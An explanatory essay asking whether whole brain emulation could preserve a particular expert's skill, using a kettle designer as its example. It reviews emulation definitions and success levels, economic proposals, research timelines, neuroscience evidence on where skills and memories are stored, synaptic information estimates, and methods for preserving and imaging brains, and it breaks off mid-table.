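# Can a scanned human brain be run as a simulation that keeps the person's skill?

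## The proposal to copy a skilled person by scanning the brain

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for scanning a particular brain in fine detail, building a computer model from the scan, and running the model so that it behaves as the brain did. Science fiction usually calls the idea "uploading". Nobody has done it for a human. The most complete models so far cover worms, fish larvae and flies, and they reproduce only a few of those animals' behaviours.

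Neuroscientists mostly want such a model for experiments. Economists are interested because the copy might be able to do a job. For example, a product designer may have spent twenty-five years on kitchen appliances. She sketches a dozen handles for a new kettle, discards most of them at a glance, knows which of the rest a factory can mould cheaply, and can tell from a foam model that people with weak wrists will dislike a handle. She can explain only some of this, so her employer cannot get her skill by interviewing her. The employer would like to keep her skill after she retires, and would prefer to have five copies of her. In this example she is the original, the person whose brain is scanned.

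### What a scan would have to capture

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals, and on the order of a hundred trillion synapses, the contacts through which one neuron affects another. A neuron receives signals through branching fibres. When their combined effect passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second, which travels down its output fibre to its synapses. There the spike usually releases a chemical that makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, so the same spike can affect one neuron strongly and another barely at all. Other chemicals called neuromodulators, such as dopamine, change how neurons and synapses respond.

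A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. These synapses weaken and recover within seconds, undergo longer-lasting changes in strength over minutes and hours, and appear or vanish over days and weeks. Neuroscientists call such lasting changes plasticity and regard them as the basis of learning. The designer's twenty-five years of practice must therefore have left physical traces in her brain, and the proposal depends on the scan detecting them.

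### Simulation and emulation

The technical report *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set the vocabulary that researchers still use. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces their internal causes at some chosen level of detail.

They give a formal version too. Let x(t) be the state of a system at time t. One rule, f, takes that state and the current input I to the next state, and another rule, g, turns the state into visible output O:

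x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has its own state X and its own rules F and G. It simulates the system if, when started from nearly the same state and given the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the system if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A model with different internal workings and a G that converts them into the right outputs is only a simulation. In the designer's case, the outputs are sketches and decisions, and f is whatever her neurons do to produce them.

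Taken strictly, this definition is too demanding for a brain. Even a system of three neurons can be chaotic, so tiny differences at the start grow until the model and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest that the model's error only has to be smaller than the noise already present in the brain, and that its behaviour only has to stay within the range expected of the original under the same noise. The designer's copy would then only have to draw a handle that she might have drawn. This relaxation is sensible, but it makes success harder to check, because nobody can test the copy by comparing its drawings with hers one by one.

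*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) draws a sharper distinction between emulation and simulation. It defines an emulation as a model that implements the same internal causal dynamics as the target "at a chosen level of biophysical detail", so that it behaves like the original for the same underlying reasons. Its example of a mere simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The report also separates whether a model counts as an emulation from how faithful it is to the original, so a model can qualify as an emulation and still be a poor one. Whether it qualifies depends on how it represents the brain, such as how accurate its wiring is, what share of the neurons it includes, and whether it has plasticity and neuromodulators. Its faithfulness can only be determined by measurement.

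For an employer, the distinction matters mostly when the work is new. A simulation fitted to the designer's past projects may do well on another kettle, but an emulation is supposed to cope with a kind of product she has never designed, because it would arrive at the design the way she would.

### From a brain to a running model

The work falls into six steps.

1. **Preserve.** Technicians fix the brain with chemicals after death, so that its structure stops decaying.
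2. **Image.** They cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and photograph each section with an electron microscope. Alternatively they swell the tissue in a gel until a light microscope can resolve the synapses.
3. **Trace.** Software follows every neuron from image to image and marks the synapses. People then correct the software's errors, a job called proofreading. The product is the connectome.
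4. **Set parameters.** Modellers give each model neuron and synapse the numbers that determine its behaviour, such as the strength of a connection. Recordings of activity in a living brain help to fix these numbers. Without recordings the modellers must infer them from structure, which leaves many of them open.
5. **Run.** A computer updates the model from moment to moment, while a real or simulated body supplies its senses and carries out its commands. This last part is called embodiment.
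6. **Test.** Researchers compare the model's activity with recordings they held back, and its behaviour with that of the original.

Sandberg and Bostrom grouped the work under three capabilities: scanning, interpreting the scan, and simulating. Zanichelli and colleagues count recording living brains as a separate capability. Anyone who wants to record the designer's neurons at work has to do it before the scan, because imaging at this resolution destroys the brain. For the same reason, the employer cannot have a copy working alongside the living designer with present methods, although five copies after her death are conceivable.

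### Which level of success the employer needs

Sandberg and Bostrom ranked several meanings of "a working brain emulation" as a series of levels. The right-hand column below shows how each level applies to the designer.

| Level | Name | What it requires | What the employer would have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at some size scale, with their properties and interactions | A catalogue of kinds of neuron and synapse |
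| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain | Images of her brain |
| 2 | Brain database | Scan and parts list combined, object by object | A file of her neurons and connections that does not run |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | Basic activity of the kind a brain produces, such as slow-wave sleep or wakefulness | A model that sleeps and wakes |
| 4 | Species-generic emulation | The full range of human behaviour and capacity to learn | Somebody who could train as a designer |
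| 5 | Individual emulation | Activity more like the original's than like any other brain's; most memories and skills retained | A model with most of her skill |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | Ability to fill a social role, for example by doing every task of a normal human job | A colleague who can do her job |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the kind the original brain would have produced | A copy that experiences its work |
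| 6c | Personal identity emulation | A continuation of the original person | The designer herself, surviving in another form |

Row 6a of the table requires an emulation to fill a role, such as a job, but not to have a particular person's skill. A species-generic emulation might meet that requirement after design school and ten years of practice. It would then be a new designer, though, and an employer can already hire one without scanning a brain. An employer who wants a particular designer's job done with her skill needs an individual emulation that also meets 6a.

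An individual emulation might not be able to do the designer's job either. Under the 2008 criterion, it "retains most memories and skills", and the missing ones could be those the employer pays for. The comparison with other brains is also a weak standard. A copy could resemble the designer more than it resembles anybody else alive and still be mediocre at design, as she might be after a stroke. Sandberg and Bostrom called the three highest criteria poorly understood and hard to put into operational terms. They wrote that it was not obvious how far success at levels 4 and 5 would lead to meeting them, and they confined their analysis to levels 1 to 5.

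An employer doesn't need an emulation to preserve the scanned person's identity. Sandberg and Bostrom describe an emulation that does so (level 6c) as one that the person about to be scanned could rationally care about as she cares about her own future. Whether five copies could each be the same woman is a hard question for her, but the answer doesn't affect the quality of their work. Whether the copies have conscious experience (level 6b) also doesn't matter to an employer who cares only about the work. Sandberg and Bostrom accordingly thought that everything up to and including level 6a could go ahead without strong metaphysical assumptions.

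### Copying without understanding

The proposal depends on copying the designer's skill without first explaining how it works, which its defenders say is possible. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that an emulator needs a database of all the relevant low-level facts about one brain and the local rules by which each part changes its state from moment to moment. If the parts and the rules are right, the large-scale behaviour follows, whether or not the people running the model can explain it. For example, if rhythmic activity across many neurons binds the features of an object into a single concept, a model with correct neurons and connections will produce that rhythm even if its builders have never heard of it. Likewise, if an eye for proportion arises from the way the designer's neurons interact, a correct model will have it too.

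Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared copying a person to porting software. An engineer can port a program to a new machine without knowing how the program works, as long as they understand the language it is written in. By this comparison, copying a person would require understanding how neurons and synapses behave, but not how the person's mind works.

The hypothesis removes less of the need for theory than the slogan suggests, as Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge. Researchers need theory to decide which data to collect, and they must understand some high-level behaviour to know whether a running model is working properly. The hypothesis also assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that a summary can replace the fine detail of a system without spoiling predictions at a larger scale. Physicists can predict a laser's overall behaviour without following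 each atom, for example, but turbulent fluid lacks this separation because small eddies keep feeding into large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that whole brain emulation is infeasible unless the brain, like the laser, allows such a summary at some level between atoms and whole regions.

Nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. In an informal poll of a small group of interested experts at the 2007 workshop, most put the required level of detail somewhere between networks of simple spiking neurons and models that also track chemical concentrations inside each part of a cell. Some thought that capturing an individual, rather than a generic human, would require at least the electrical details of each neuron's membrane. No measurement has since replaced these opinions, and Zanichelli and colleagues still list the question as central and unresolved.

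### Who has proposed copying workers

The economic case goes back to 1994, when the economist Hanson used a contract lawyer as his example. A copy of a trained emulation could start earning at once, without the upbringing and training that a human worker needs. If the emulated lawyer is willing to be copied whenever the copy can expect a tolerable living, and lenders will pay for the hardware, copies multiply until wages in contract law fall to the least that she or some other emulation will accept. Hanson concluded that a large fraction of all contract lawyers could be copies of one person. In *The Age of Em*, he later extended the scenario to an entire economy, in which employers make many copies of a small number of highly productive people.

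Contract law was a convenient example, since clients may well prefer a standard product with a known reputation. Hanson noted that a large family of copies might do worse in creative trades because its members would think too much alike. Five copies of the designer, for example, would probably not produce five times the range of ideas, though they could complete five times as many briefs in her style. He also observed that each job is somewhat different and that people learn most of a job by watching and working with colleagues. A copy would keep what the designer had learned this way in her old job, but would have to learn a new one much as she would.

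Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* considers whether emulated people could make it safer to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Psychologists know a lot about people, so a project could choose its candidates carefully, then run many sped-up copies of them to monitor less humanlike systems. On internet forums, one writer proposed emulating a trusted and highly intelligent person as a more promising approach than designing a safe AI directly. Another imagined emulated minds that could solve any problem a world-class engineer can, each trained to the highest current level in every human skill and running far faster than a human brain.

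Hanson's 1994 article and these forum proposals do not mention product designers, and the closest examples they give are the engineers. They also do not examine any particular skill closely enough to establish what a copy would have to preserve.

A reader of the engineering proposal raised an objection that applies to all the proposals. He wrote that nobody knows how the details of a brain relate to what its owner is good at, and that scanning a person does not begin to show how to extend that person's abilities into new fields. The proposer replied that anybody would become very good at anything if they had the equivalent of a thousand years to practise and operators who adjusted their neural structure to remove obstacles. The critic answered that very good is not the same as extraordinary, and that people who practise for ten thousand hours do not all gain the same mastery of a field, but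 each master a particular angle on it.

Our ignorance of how the brain produces skill is a weaker objection to plain copying than to improving the copy. If the hypothesis of parts and local rules is correct, a complete copy would keep the skill even though nobody could explain it. Adjusting the designer's brain to make her a better engineer, however, would require the knowledge we lack. The same knowledge is needed when the copy leaves something out, as it must, because no scan records everything and every model simplifies. Without knowing which details carry the skill, nobody can say in advance whether a given simplification would damage the designer's sense of smell or her judgement of proportion. An employer would want this designer in particular because a replacement would lack her angle on the work, as the critic's remark about mastery implies.

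### Whether it could arrive in time to matter

Hanson's scenario assumed that emulation would come before AI of human ability. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, he said that researchers with at least twenty years in AI typically thought their field had come 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human ability in that time, which implied two to four centuries in all. That estimate now looks badly wrong, and the debate in 2026 is about whether emulation will come too late to matter. The forum writer djbinder argues that it will in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. He expects AGI within twenty years and probably within five to ten, while forecasts for a human emulation start in the 2040s. Even with an AGI's help, he thinks emulation could easily take more than another year, because cultured neurons take months to mature and the method has to be tested on at least one mouse brain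 before a human brain is scanned. He estimates that running one emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour, compared with $200 an hour for a senior human professional, and he expects purpose-built AI to be cheaper than both.

The case for the proposal is that the obstacles have been falling quickly. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), recalls a 2023 estimate that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and $7–21 billion in proofreading alone. He now sees a path to doing it in about five years for $100 million, using tissue expansion, molecular labels that tell neurons apart, and tracing software that does most of the proofreading. djbinder concedes that emulation would arrive sooner if it received as much money as AI does today, and that a worldwide halt to AI development could give it time to mature, but he gives only about a 1 per cent chance that the world both agrees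 to such a halt and has a use for emulations. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that partial emulations would come first and that AI developers would exploit them, so a push for emulation might speed up AI. One commenter on that essay mostly agrees but would welcome the mapping of whole-brain connectomes.

Schons does not expect AI to shorten the schedule much, because so much of the work is handling tissue, and chemistry limits how fast that can be done. His optimistic date for a first human emulation is the late 2040s, give or take 20 to 50 years, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. He expects the first emulations to be generic, with nobody's particular memories or personality, because modellers will almost certainly have to pool data from many brains to get enough of it. That is level 4 on the 2008 ladder. The designer's employer would need a copy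 of a particular person, which is level 5, and Schons offers no date for that.

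## Where a skill is stored in the brain

Practice has probably left traces throughout the designer's brain, because her skill consists of several abilities that depend on different brain systems.

Part of her skill is factual knowledge, such as which plastics turn yellow in steam and what a steel mould costs. The hippocampus, deep in each temporal lobe, is essential for forming new memories of facts and events. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, holds much of what a person has known for years. Her perception and judgement, which let her reject a handle at a glance, draw on visual areas of the neocortex and on frontal areas that help evaluate options. Her habits when searching for a design, such as sketching a dozen variants before refining one, depend on the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. It works in loops with the striatum, a structure beneath the neocortex that helps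 select actions. The practised movements of her drawing hand depend on the motor cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum, which adjusts movements as they happen.

Neuroscientists know most about the movement part of a skill, which relies on different brain regions as the skill matures. According to the review *Reopening Motor Learning Windows*, early practice engages prefrontal and premotor cortex and the front of the striatum, and activity later moves to sensorimotor areas further back. In non-human primates, damage to the front of the striatum impairs learning but spares familiar sequences, while damage to the rear abolishes them. A skill can also stop depending on the motor cortex. *Refinement of efficient encodings of movement in the dorsolateral striatum throughout learning* cites experiments in which damage to the motor cortex affected a skill if it came before training, but not once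 the animals were well trained. Varani, Mailhes-Hamon and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple functions of cerebello-thalamic neurons in learning and offline consolidation*, silenced two output pathways of the cerebellum in mice and found that one contributes to learning and performing a skill, and the other to consolidating it between sessions.

A scan of the designer's motor cortex alone might therefore miss her skill at pen strokes she has drawn for decades. There is much less evidence on expert judgement, and most of the experiments below concern movement or fear in mice.

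### How practice changes a synapse

Most excitatory synapses in the neocortex sit on dendritic spines, small protrusions from the branches on which a neuron receives its signals. When the sending and receiving neurons repeatedly fire together, the spine can swell and gain receptors, the molecules that respond to the sender's chemical. The sender's next spike then has a larger effect on the receiving neuron. Neuroscientists call this lasting increase long-term potentiation. Other patterns of activity weaken the synapse and shrink the spine or remove it.

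Hoshiba, Wada and Hayashi-Takagi (2017), in *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning*, explain how changes in spine size could store information. Suppose one group of neurons connects to two others, A and B. If practice enlarges the spines on A, activity in the first group makes A fire. If practice enlarges the spines on B and shrinks those on A, the same activity makes B fire instead. The pattern of connection strengths determines which neurons respond to a given input and, after many further steps, whether the designer keeps or discards a sketch.

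*Dendritic Spine Plasticity* describes an experiment in which Xu and colleagues watched spines change as mice learned to reach through a narrow gap for a food pellet. New spines soon appeared in the part of the motor cortex that controls the paw. About half of them survived for eight days, a larger share than is normal for new spines, and mice that kept more of them performed better. Further practice also removed old spines faster than usual, so the total eventually returned to the level of untrained mice. We could therefore learn little about the designer's experience by counting her synapses.

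*Learning-Dependent Dendritic Spine Plasticity Is Reduced in the Aged Mouse Cortex* reports how training mice to balance on a rotating rod (the rotarod task) affected the growth of dendritic spines. Over two days, 7.1 per cent of spines in trained young adult mice were new, compared with 3.1 per cent in untrained ones. In old mice the figures were 4.0 and 3.3 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The samples were small (four mice in the young adult comparison), but other work also suggests that age changes how a brain records what it learns. In *Aging-independent decrease of complex multi-spine boutons in hippocampal area CA1*, Martinez-Serra, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that under some conditions young and aged mice form equally good fear memories. The memory depends on potentiation, the strengthening of synapses, in the young mice but not in the aged ones, whose neurons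 instead gain additional inputs on existing spines. The designer did some of her learning at thirty and some at fifty-five, so modellers may need more than one rule to read all of what she learned.

Learning also changes the sending side of the synapse, where swellings on the output fibre, called boutons, release its chemical. *Remodelling of corticostriatal axonal boutons during motor learning* reports on thousands of boutons on fibres running from the motor cortex to the striatum in mice. New boutons tended to be active during rewarded movements and to survive, while learning eliminated boutons active during unrewarded movements.

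### Erasing a learned movement with light

Hayashi-Takagi, Yagishita and colleagues tested whether a skill depends on the spines that grow during practice or whether that growth is a by-product of learning. In *Labelling and optical erasure of synaptic memory traces in the motor cortex* (2015), they gave mice an engineered protein that gathers in recently formed or enlarged spines. Blue light activates the protein and shrinks those spines, while their unlabelled neighbours keep their size.

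After the mice learned the rotarod, the researchers shone blue light on their motor cortex, and the mice lost the skill. Control mice, which carried only a fluorescent marker, kept the skill under the same light. Mice also kept the rotarod skill when the researchers shrank spines enlarged by a different movement task in the same part of the cortex, so general damage to the area cannot easily explain the loss.

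The labelled spines were a small minority. Hoshiba and colleagues report that, in the upper layers of the motor cortex, training remodelled 14.7 per cent of the spines in a population that made up 16.4 per cent of the neurons. When mice learned the rotarod and then learned to cross a beam, more than half of the spines potentiated by the second task had not been potentiated by the first. Retraining on the rotarod enlarged the same spines as before. The two tasks shared many more neurons than synapses, so a record of which neurons take part in each skill would not separate the two skills. This is a good argument for scanning at the level of synapses.

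This is the best causal evidence that a movement skill depends on particular synapses, but it concerns a very new skill. *The Role of Rac GTPase in Dendritic Spine Morphogenesis and Memory* reports that light disrupted the learning immediately after training or one day later, but not two days later. The experimenters think that by the second day the protein was marking spines that had enlarged spontaneously. If so, the failure on day two is not evidence about where an older skill is stored, and nobody has run the equivalent test on a movement practised for years. The method can also only shrink spines, not restore them, so the researchers could not test whether returning the spines to their earlier sizes would bring back the skill.

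*Dual Engram Architecture within a Single Striatal Cell Type* (2026) comes closer to building a memory. Animals pressed a lever that triggered pulses of light, which strengthened synapses from the prefrontal cortex onto one class of neuron in the striatum. Cues accompanied each press. Strengthening this one pathway was enough to produce the cue-driven seeking seen in relapse, even in animals that had never had alcohol. But seeking a lever is very different from a skill such as judging proportion, and the experiment strengthened a whole pathway, whereas a copy of a brain would need the right strength at each synapse.

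### Groups of neurons that carry a memory

Neuroscientists call the physical trace of a memory an engram. In the best-known experiments, they modify mice so that hippocampal neurons active during a frightening event become sensitive to light. When light later reactivates those neurons, the mice freeze as if they remembered the event.

Even a simple fear memory involves separate groups of neurons. *Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning* (2026) distinguishes neurons that respond to the shock from neurons that are active while the mouse freezes. The two groups barely overlap, and each is necessary and sufficient for recalling the fear. But only reactivating the "freezing" cells with light left the mice afraid after the light went off.

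Another experiment suggests that memory depends on more than synaptic strength. Right after fear training, Ryan and colleagues, whose work Hoshiba and colleagues review, gave mice a drug that blocks the protein production needed for lasting potentiation. The mice later showed no fear in the place where they had received the shock, but they froze when light reactivated the neurons that had been active during training, so something about the memory had survived without the strengthening. *Restoring access to long-term social recognition memories disrupted by sleep deprivation* (2026) reports a similar result in mice that lost six hours of sleep after meeting another mouse. They later failed to recognise it, but reactivating the right neurons restored the recognition. *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration* cautions that light also alters the excitability of neurons outside the engram,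 so some of the improvement may have other causes.

Hoshiba and colleagues reconcile the drug experiment with the synaptic theory by suggesting that potentiation, the strengthening of synapses, lets an ordinary cue activate the right group of neurons. This matters to the employer because a copy with the right groups of neurons but the wrong synaptic strengths might contain the designer's knowledge of handles and still fail to use it when shown a kettle.

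It is also unclear what an engram looks like in a wiring diagram. Uytiepo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus*, used electron microscopy to reconstruct neurons that had been active during learning. They found that these neurons were not strongly biased toward connecting with one another, contrary to the rule that neurons that fire together wire together. Instead, the neurons had expanded their connections through boutons that each contact several partners, whether or not those partners had been active too. *GRASPing experience-dependent protein expression signatures enriched for hippocampal engram cell synapses* (2026), however, cites imaging of the same pathway in which the engram neurons were already better connected to each other before learning, and learning added new synapses between them. This disagreement would seriously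 hinder anyone trying to find one memory in a scan. It matters less for an emulation, which copies all the connections without identifying which belong to which memory.

### What survives when the brain goes silent

The proposal requires skill to be stored in lasting brain structure, because a scan of a dead brain records no activity. The simplest argument that it is stored this way comes from people whose brain activity has stopped and restarted. In deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, surgeons cool the patient and halt the blood flow, and the brain's electrical activity ceases for a time. *Structural brain preservation* reports that this has no major effect on long-term memory or personality, and that avalanche victims whose hearts stopped in the cold have recovered with their memories. If the designer's skill existed only as ongoing activity, she would lose it during such an operation.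 Deep anaesthesia, which can suppress most cortical activity, is weaker evidence for the same conclusion.

Drugs that block the production of new proteins disrupt a memory if given during or shortly after training. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) cites work in which the same treatment six or more days later had no effect on recall. An established memory seems able to survive a pause in the cell's protein production as well as a pause in its signalling.

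I would stop short of the conclusion that a connectome is enough.

The argument rules out ongoing activity as the store, but a cooled brain keeps all its molecules as well as its wiring, and any of them could have preserved the skill. Spines are probably not the only store. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues point to a finding that spines on mature hippocampal neurons disappear in the cold and reappear in the same places on rewarming, so something else must mark those places. Nor does "no major effect on memory" show that a professional skill is intact. A patient can recognise her family and recall her career without anybody checking whether she still picks the better of two handles.

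Very recent memories are more fragile because they probably depend on temporary states of the cells. The copy might not know what the designer was thinking just before she died, but that would matter little to the employer.

### Stores other than the excitatory synapse

Several other structures change with learning, and they could hold part of a skill or help to maintain it.

**Inhibitory synapses** make the receiving neuron less likely to fire. *Learning reorganizes dendritic and stabilizes axon initial segment inhibitory synapses* (2026) reports a two-week study of them in the mouse hippocampus. Fear training rearranged those on the dendrites and stabilised those at the start of the output fibre, where spikes begin. A good wiring diagram would include these synapses.

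Learning can alter a neuron's ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through its membrane. These channels determine the neuron's excitability, or how readily it fires in response to input, so altering them would change its response to every synapse at once. In rabbits that have learned to blink at a tone, hippocampal neurons are more excitable for some days, but the habit lasts months longer. This suggests that the increased excitability helps form the memory more than it helps keep it.

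A skill may be stored in molecules inside brain cells, for example as chemical tags on proteins or DNA. The best-known evidence concerns PKMzeta, an enzyme that stays active long after learning. Injecting rats with a drug that inhibits PKMzeta can erase well-established memories, but mice bred without the enzyme still learn and remember, so the drug may act on something else.

Some neurons are surrounded by a mesh of sugars and proteins called a perineuronal net. In adult rodents, retraining normally suppresses a fear memory without erasing it. But if researchers dissolve the nets in the amygdala, a region central to fear, before fear training, later retraining can erase the memory. The nets therefore appear to protect memories, but this doesn't show that they store them.

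**Myelin**, the fatty insulation around output fibres, affects how fast spikes travel. Mice that cannot make new myelin struggle to learn to run on a wheel with irregular rungs, but mice that learned before losing this ability can still run on it.

Synapses are still the leading candidate, but this evidence means that a scan limited to wiring could leave out something the skill needs. Zanichelli and colleagues note that electron microscopy captures little about receptor types or ion channels.

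### What neuroscientists believe

Between August and October 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists about this. Thirty-three had published on engrams or related topics, and 279 had presented at Cosyne, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. Only 12.1 per cent of the invited engram researchers and 7.3 per cent of the invited Cosyne presenters replied, and about a quarter of those who replied did not finish the survey.

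In a survey, 70.5 per cent of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in connectivity and synaptic strength, rather than molecular or subcellular details. Fewer, 45.6 per cent, thought it possible in principle to read out a specific memory from a static map of an entire brain, even one that recorded the state of individual biomolecules, and 32.1 per cent did not. Respondents reached no consensus on how detailed the map would need to be.

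The respondents also considered whether a detailed structural map of one animal's brain, together with recordings of activity from other members of its species, could in theory yield an emulation with the original animal's long-term memory behaviour. The median probability they gave was 40 per cent, rising to 62 per cent if the recordings came from the same animal. If they are right, an employer should want to record the designer's brain activity while she is alive.

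Respondents were more divided than the medians suggest. On a related question, whether a well-preserved brain would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories, the median estimate was 41 per cent, but answers clustered around 10 and 75 per cent. The engram researchers gave lower estimates than the conference group, at 30 against 50 per cent, although the difference was not statistically significant.

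The respondents also gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 per cent confident that somebody would have emulated each of three species. The medians were:

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* (a worm with 302 neurons) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The human date is some eighty years later than the late 2040s, Schons's optimistic case. Both dates are estimates, and expertise in memory made no noticeable difference to people's views on whether a preserved brain keeps its memories. The survey paper acknowledges a further problem for skill, which is that the survey did not ask separately about memories of events and practised procedures. A respondent could give 40 per cent for "long-term memory" while expecting the designer's knowledge of facts to survive and her judgement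 to be lost, or the reverse.

### Fifty-nine terabytes, and why a scan needs more

If synapses hold most of the designer's skill, one can estimate how much information their strengths could contain. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) examined a block of rat hippocampus measuring 6 by 6 by 5 thousandths of a millimetre in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*. In a few places, one output fibre made two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses had the same history of activity and should be equally strong, so any difference in their size shows how imprecisely the brain sets synaptic strength.

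The pairs matched closely. The typical variation within a pair was 8.3 per cent of the average size, while the largest spine heads in the block were about sixty times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues calculated that about 26 distinguishable sizes fit into that range. Choosing one of 26 options takes log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. For a human brain with 10¹⁴ synapses:

10¹⁴ × 4.7 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 5.9 × 10¹³ bytes, or 59 terabytes

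That would fit on a few large hard drives. Later work has lowered the figure somewhat. In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same block by sorting the spines into non-overlapping bins, and found 24 sizes, give or take five. That gives 4.1 bits per synapse at the frequencies they observed, or 4.59 bits if all sizes are equally common, which would mean 51 to 57 terabytes for a whole brain. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* reports only 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine across several mammals, which would mean 24 to 43 terabytes. Samavat and colleagues measured precision from just ten pairs, and applying any of these results to a whole human brain assumes that its synapses resemble the sampled ones.

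The total is also a capacity, the most that the synapses could store. It includes the synapses that let the designer walk, speak and recognise her sister, and nobody knows what share of it is used for her skill at designing kettles.

A scan has to collect far more than synaptic strengths, which are useless without a record of which neurons each synapse connects. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, includes the identities of both neurons in the storage each synapse requires, along with the position and size of the contact in fuller models. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits. Even if a file groups synapses by neuron, so that each entry names only the partner, the identities take up roughly 450 terabytes, nearly eight times as much as the strengths. Cell types, receptors and any of the other stores of skill would add to that.

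The raw images are larger still, because a microscope has to record the whole volume in enough detail for software to find the strengths and addresses. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the data for even a small mammalian brain could reach the exabyte scale. One exabyte is a million terabytes.

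## Preserving, imaging and tracing a whole brain

A hospital scanner cannot collect data in this detail. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) divides the head into small boxes called voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels, and measures one value for each. A typical voxel is about a millimetre on each side. Synapses are 200 to 800 nanometres wide, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. If we take 500 nanometres as typical, the number of synapse-sized boxes that fit into one voxel is:

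1 mm³ ÷ (0.0005 mm)³ = 8 × 10⁹, or eight billion

The one cubic millimetre of human cortex that researchers have mapped contains about 150 million synapses, even though cell bodies, fibres and blood vessels take up most of the space. An MRI voxel of that size reduces them all to a single number. A scanner ten times sharper in every direction would still combine about 150,000 synapses in each voxel. An MRI scan could show the designer's doctor a tumour or the regions that grow busy when she draws, but it couldn't show which of her neurons connect to which.

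Tracing those connections requires voxels of about 10 to 20 nanometres, because the thinnest axons (output fibres) are only about 50 nanometres across. At 20 nanometres, a human brain contains about 1.5 × 10²⁰ voxels, roughly the number of pixels in a photograph of the Earth's entire surface if each pixel covered 2 millimetres. No instrument can resolve such detail through a skull, so researchers have to remove the brain, cut it into pieces and image them under a microscope.

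### Fixing the brain before it decays

Technicians fix a brain by pumping a fixative such as formaldehyde or glutaraldehyde through its blood vessels. The fixative holds the cells in place by bonding neighbouring proteins together. With a laboratory animal, technicians do this as part of killing it, while the vessels are still open. The brain of a person who dies in a hospital bed is harder to preserve because blood clots and cells swell during any delay, so the employer would want a team standing by.

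The designer might also die decades before anybody could scan her brain, and fixed tissue slowly deteriorates. Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation is a method for storing it longer. Technicians fix the brain with glutaraldehyde, gradually replace much of its water with antifreeze, and cool it to about −135 °C, at which point it turns into a glass instead of forming ice crystals. In 2015, Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy described using the method on rabbit and pig brains. After rewarming, the synapses looked crisp under the electron microscope and the fibres were easy to follow. The method preserves only structure, since the fixative kills every cell. A pig's brain is also much smaller than a human's, and the researchers examined samples from several regions, which is a weaker test than tracing a whole preserved brain. Nobody has done that yet.

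Surgeons removed the best-mapped piece of human brain from a living patient during an operation for epilepsy. Mapping it showed that researchers can image human synapses in fresh tissue, but provided little evidence about preservation after death.

### Cutting and photographing the tissue

The established method for imaging brain tissue uses electron microscopes. Technicians first soak the tissue in heavy metals such as osmium, which make cell membranes visible under an electron beam. They then cut the tissue into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick.

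Cutting alone would take a long time. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2025) describes an automated system called GridTape that collects over 4,000 sections a day, each about a millimetre square. If the sections are 40 nanometres thick, that is 0.16 cubic millimetres of brain a day. At that rate, one machine would need more than eight years to cut a mouse brain, which is about 500 cubic millimetres, and some 20,000 years to cut a human brain, which is about 2,400 times larger. Wider blades would help, and other groups have reliably cut sections of 3 by 3 millimetres. But sections can warp, fold or go missing, and a lost section leaves a gap in every neuron that passed through it.

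Some electron microscopes send the beam through a thin section, and others scan the surface of a section or block. In one variant of surface scanning, an ion beam shaves 5 to 20 nanometres off the block after each picture. This gives very fine depth resolution but destroys the tissue, so no layer can be imaged again.

The fastest scanning microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller ones. Each can record 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but downtime and sample changes reduce the average to 100 to 200 million. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a mouse brain contains 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels. One microscope working at 200 million voxels a second would need 79 years to image it, and twenty would need about four.

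Collins and colleagues calculated how long imaging would take with $100 million worth of electron microscopes, based on three existing systems:

| System | Microscopes for $100 million | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified second-hand microscopes, used on 1 mm³ of brain tissue | 400 | 3.75 years | 9,000 years |
| 61-beam scanning microscope, used for the human cortex sample | 25 | 17.5 years | about 42,000 years |
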